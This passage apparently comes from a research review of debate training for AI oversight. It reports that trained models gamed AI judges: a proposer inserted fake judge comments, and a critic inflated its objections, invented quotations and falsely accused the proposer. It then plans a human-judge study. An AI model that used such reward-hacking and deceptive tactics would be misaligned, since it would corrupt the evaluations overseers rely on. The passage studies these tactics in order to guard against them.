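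The unopposed model learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers didn't see these tactics late in training with a critic, although the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts.

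But the critic also hacked the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its objections grew longer until it won almost every debate, and the researchers report in their summary that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse. Even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but these critics learned to attack them anyway because the reward favored attacks. People designing a human experiment can't assume that a trained debater will stay honest just because they tell it to.

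A word limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Some of the stability may have come from slower learning, since debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic. Slower learning can't explain the higher peak, but training without a critic at the same slow pace would show how much it delays hacking. The estimated 99.87% chance that debate had the higher peak is too high because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge.

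Another test weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Letting the proposer reply to the critic then improved both the judge's verdicts and the proposer's accuracy, although the reply didn't help with the normal judge. The critic facing the weak judge invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. A rebuttal lets the proposer expose such false claims, which is a good reason to include one when human judges can't check the mathematics.

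The studies disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues found that optimizing the critic made little difference, but in the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, untrained critics did no better than no critic. A human experiment should therefore include both trained and untrained critics.

### What a test with human judges would need

All of these training experiments used AI judges. A person might see through a solution that impersonates the judge but be impressed by a confident lie that a model would check.

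People can't supply all the verdicts training requires. Wells and colleagues used 512 debates for each training step, so 100 steps took about 51,000 verdicts. At 11 minutes per verdict, as in Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, human judges would need about 9,400 hours. It is more practical to train a model to predict human verdicts from a few thousand debates, then train the debaters against that model.

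The model's predicted verdicts would become less reliable as the debaters learned to exploit it, so researchers would have to update it regularly with new human verdicts. Otherwise, the debaters might learn tricks that work on the model but fail on people, and the study would underestimate how easily human judges can be exploited.

The main test should save the debaters at several stages of training and show their debates to new judges. Each stage needs new questions with known answers, assigned at random so that later stages don't get harder ones. With five stages and 256 independent sessions at each, which is enough to detect a fall from 84% to 74% between two stages, judging would take about 235 hours. The study also needs these comparisons:

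- **Consultants with the same amount of training.** They show whether an opponent protects people from a persuasive adviser.
- **Trained debaters against untrained ones.** If a trained liar beats an untrained honest debater but not a trained one, the protection depends on keeping the two sides equally skilled.
- **Judges who didn't supply training verdicts.** They show whether the debaters have learned weaknesses that people share or the habits of a few individuals.

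If the debaters choose their own answers, researchers should measure how accurate those answers are and how much more often judges accept correct answers than wrong ones. Average judge accuracy could fall while the answers improve, as it did with the AI judges. They should also read the debates that the false side won and test any new tactic on both sides, as Liu and colleagues did, to find out whether it helps the false side in particular or whichever side uses it.

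Because the study would train AI systems to mislead its participants, the questions should concern harmless subjects, and researchers should tell judges the correct answers and the debaters' tactics afterward. The researchers should decide in advance how large a fall in accuracy would count against debate. They should also continue training until the debaters' win rate against earlier versions stops rising. If they stop sooner, judges may do well only because the debaters haven't yet found the judges' weaknesses.
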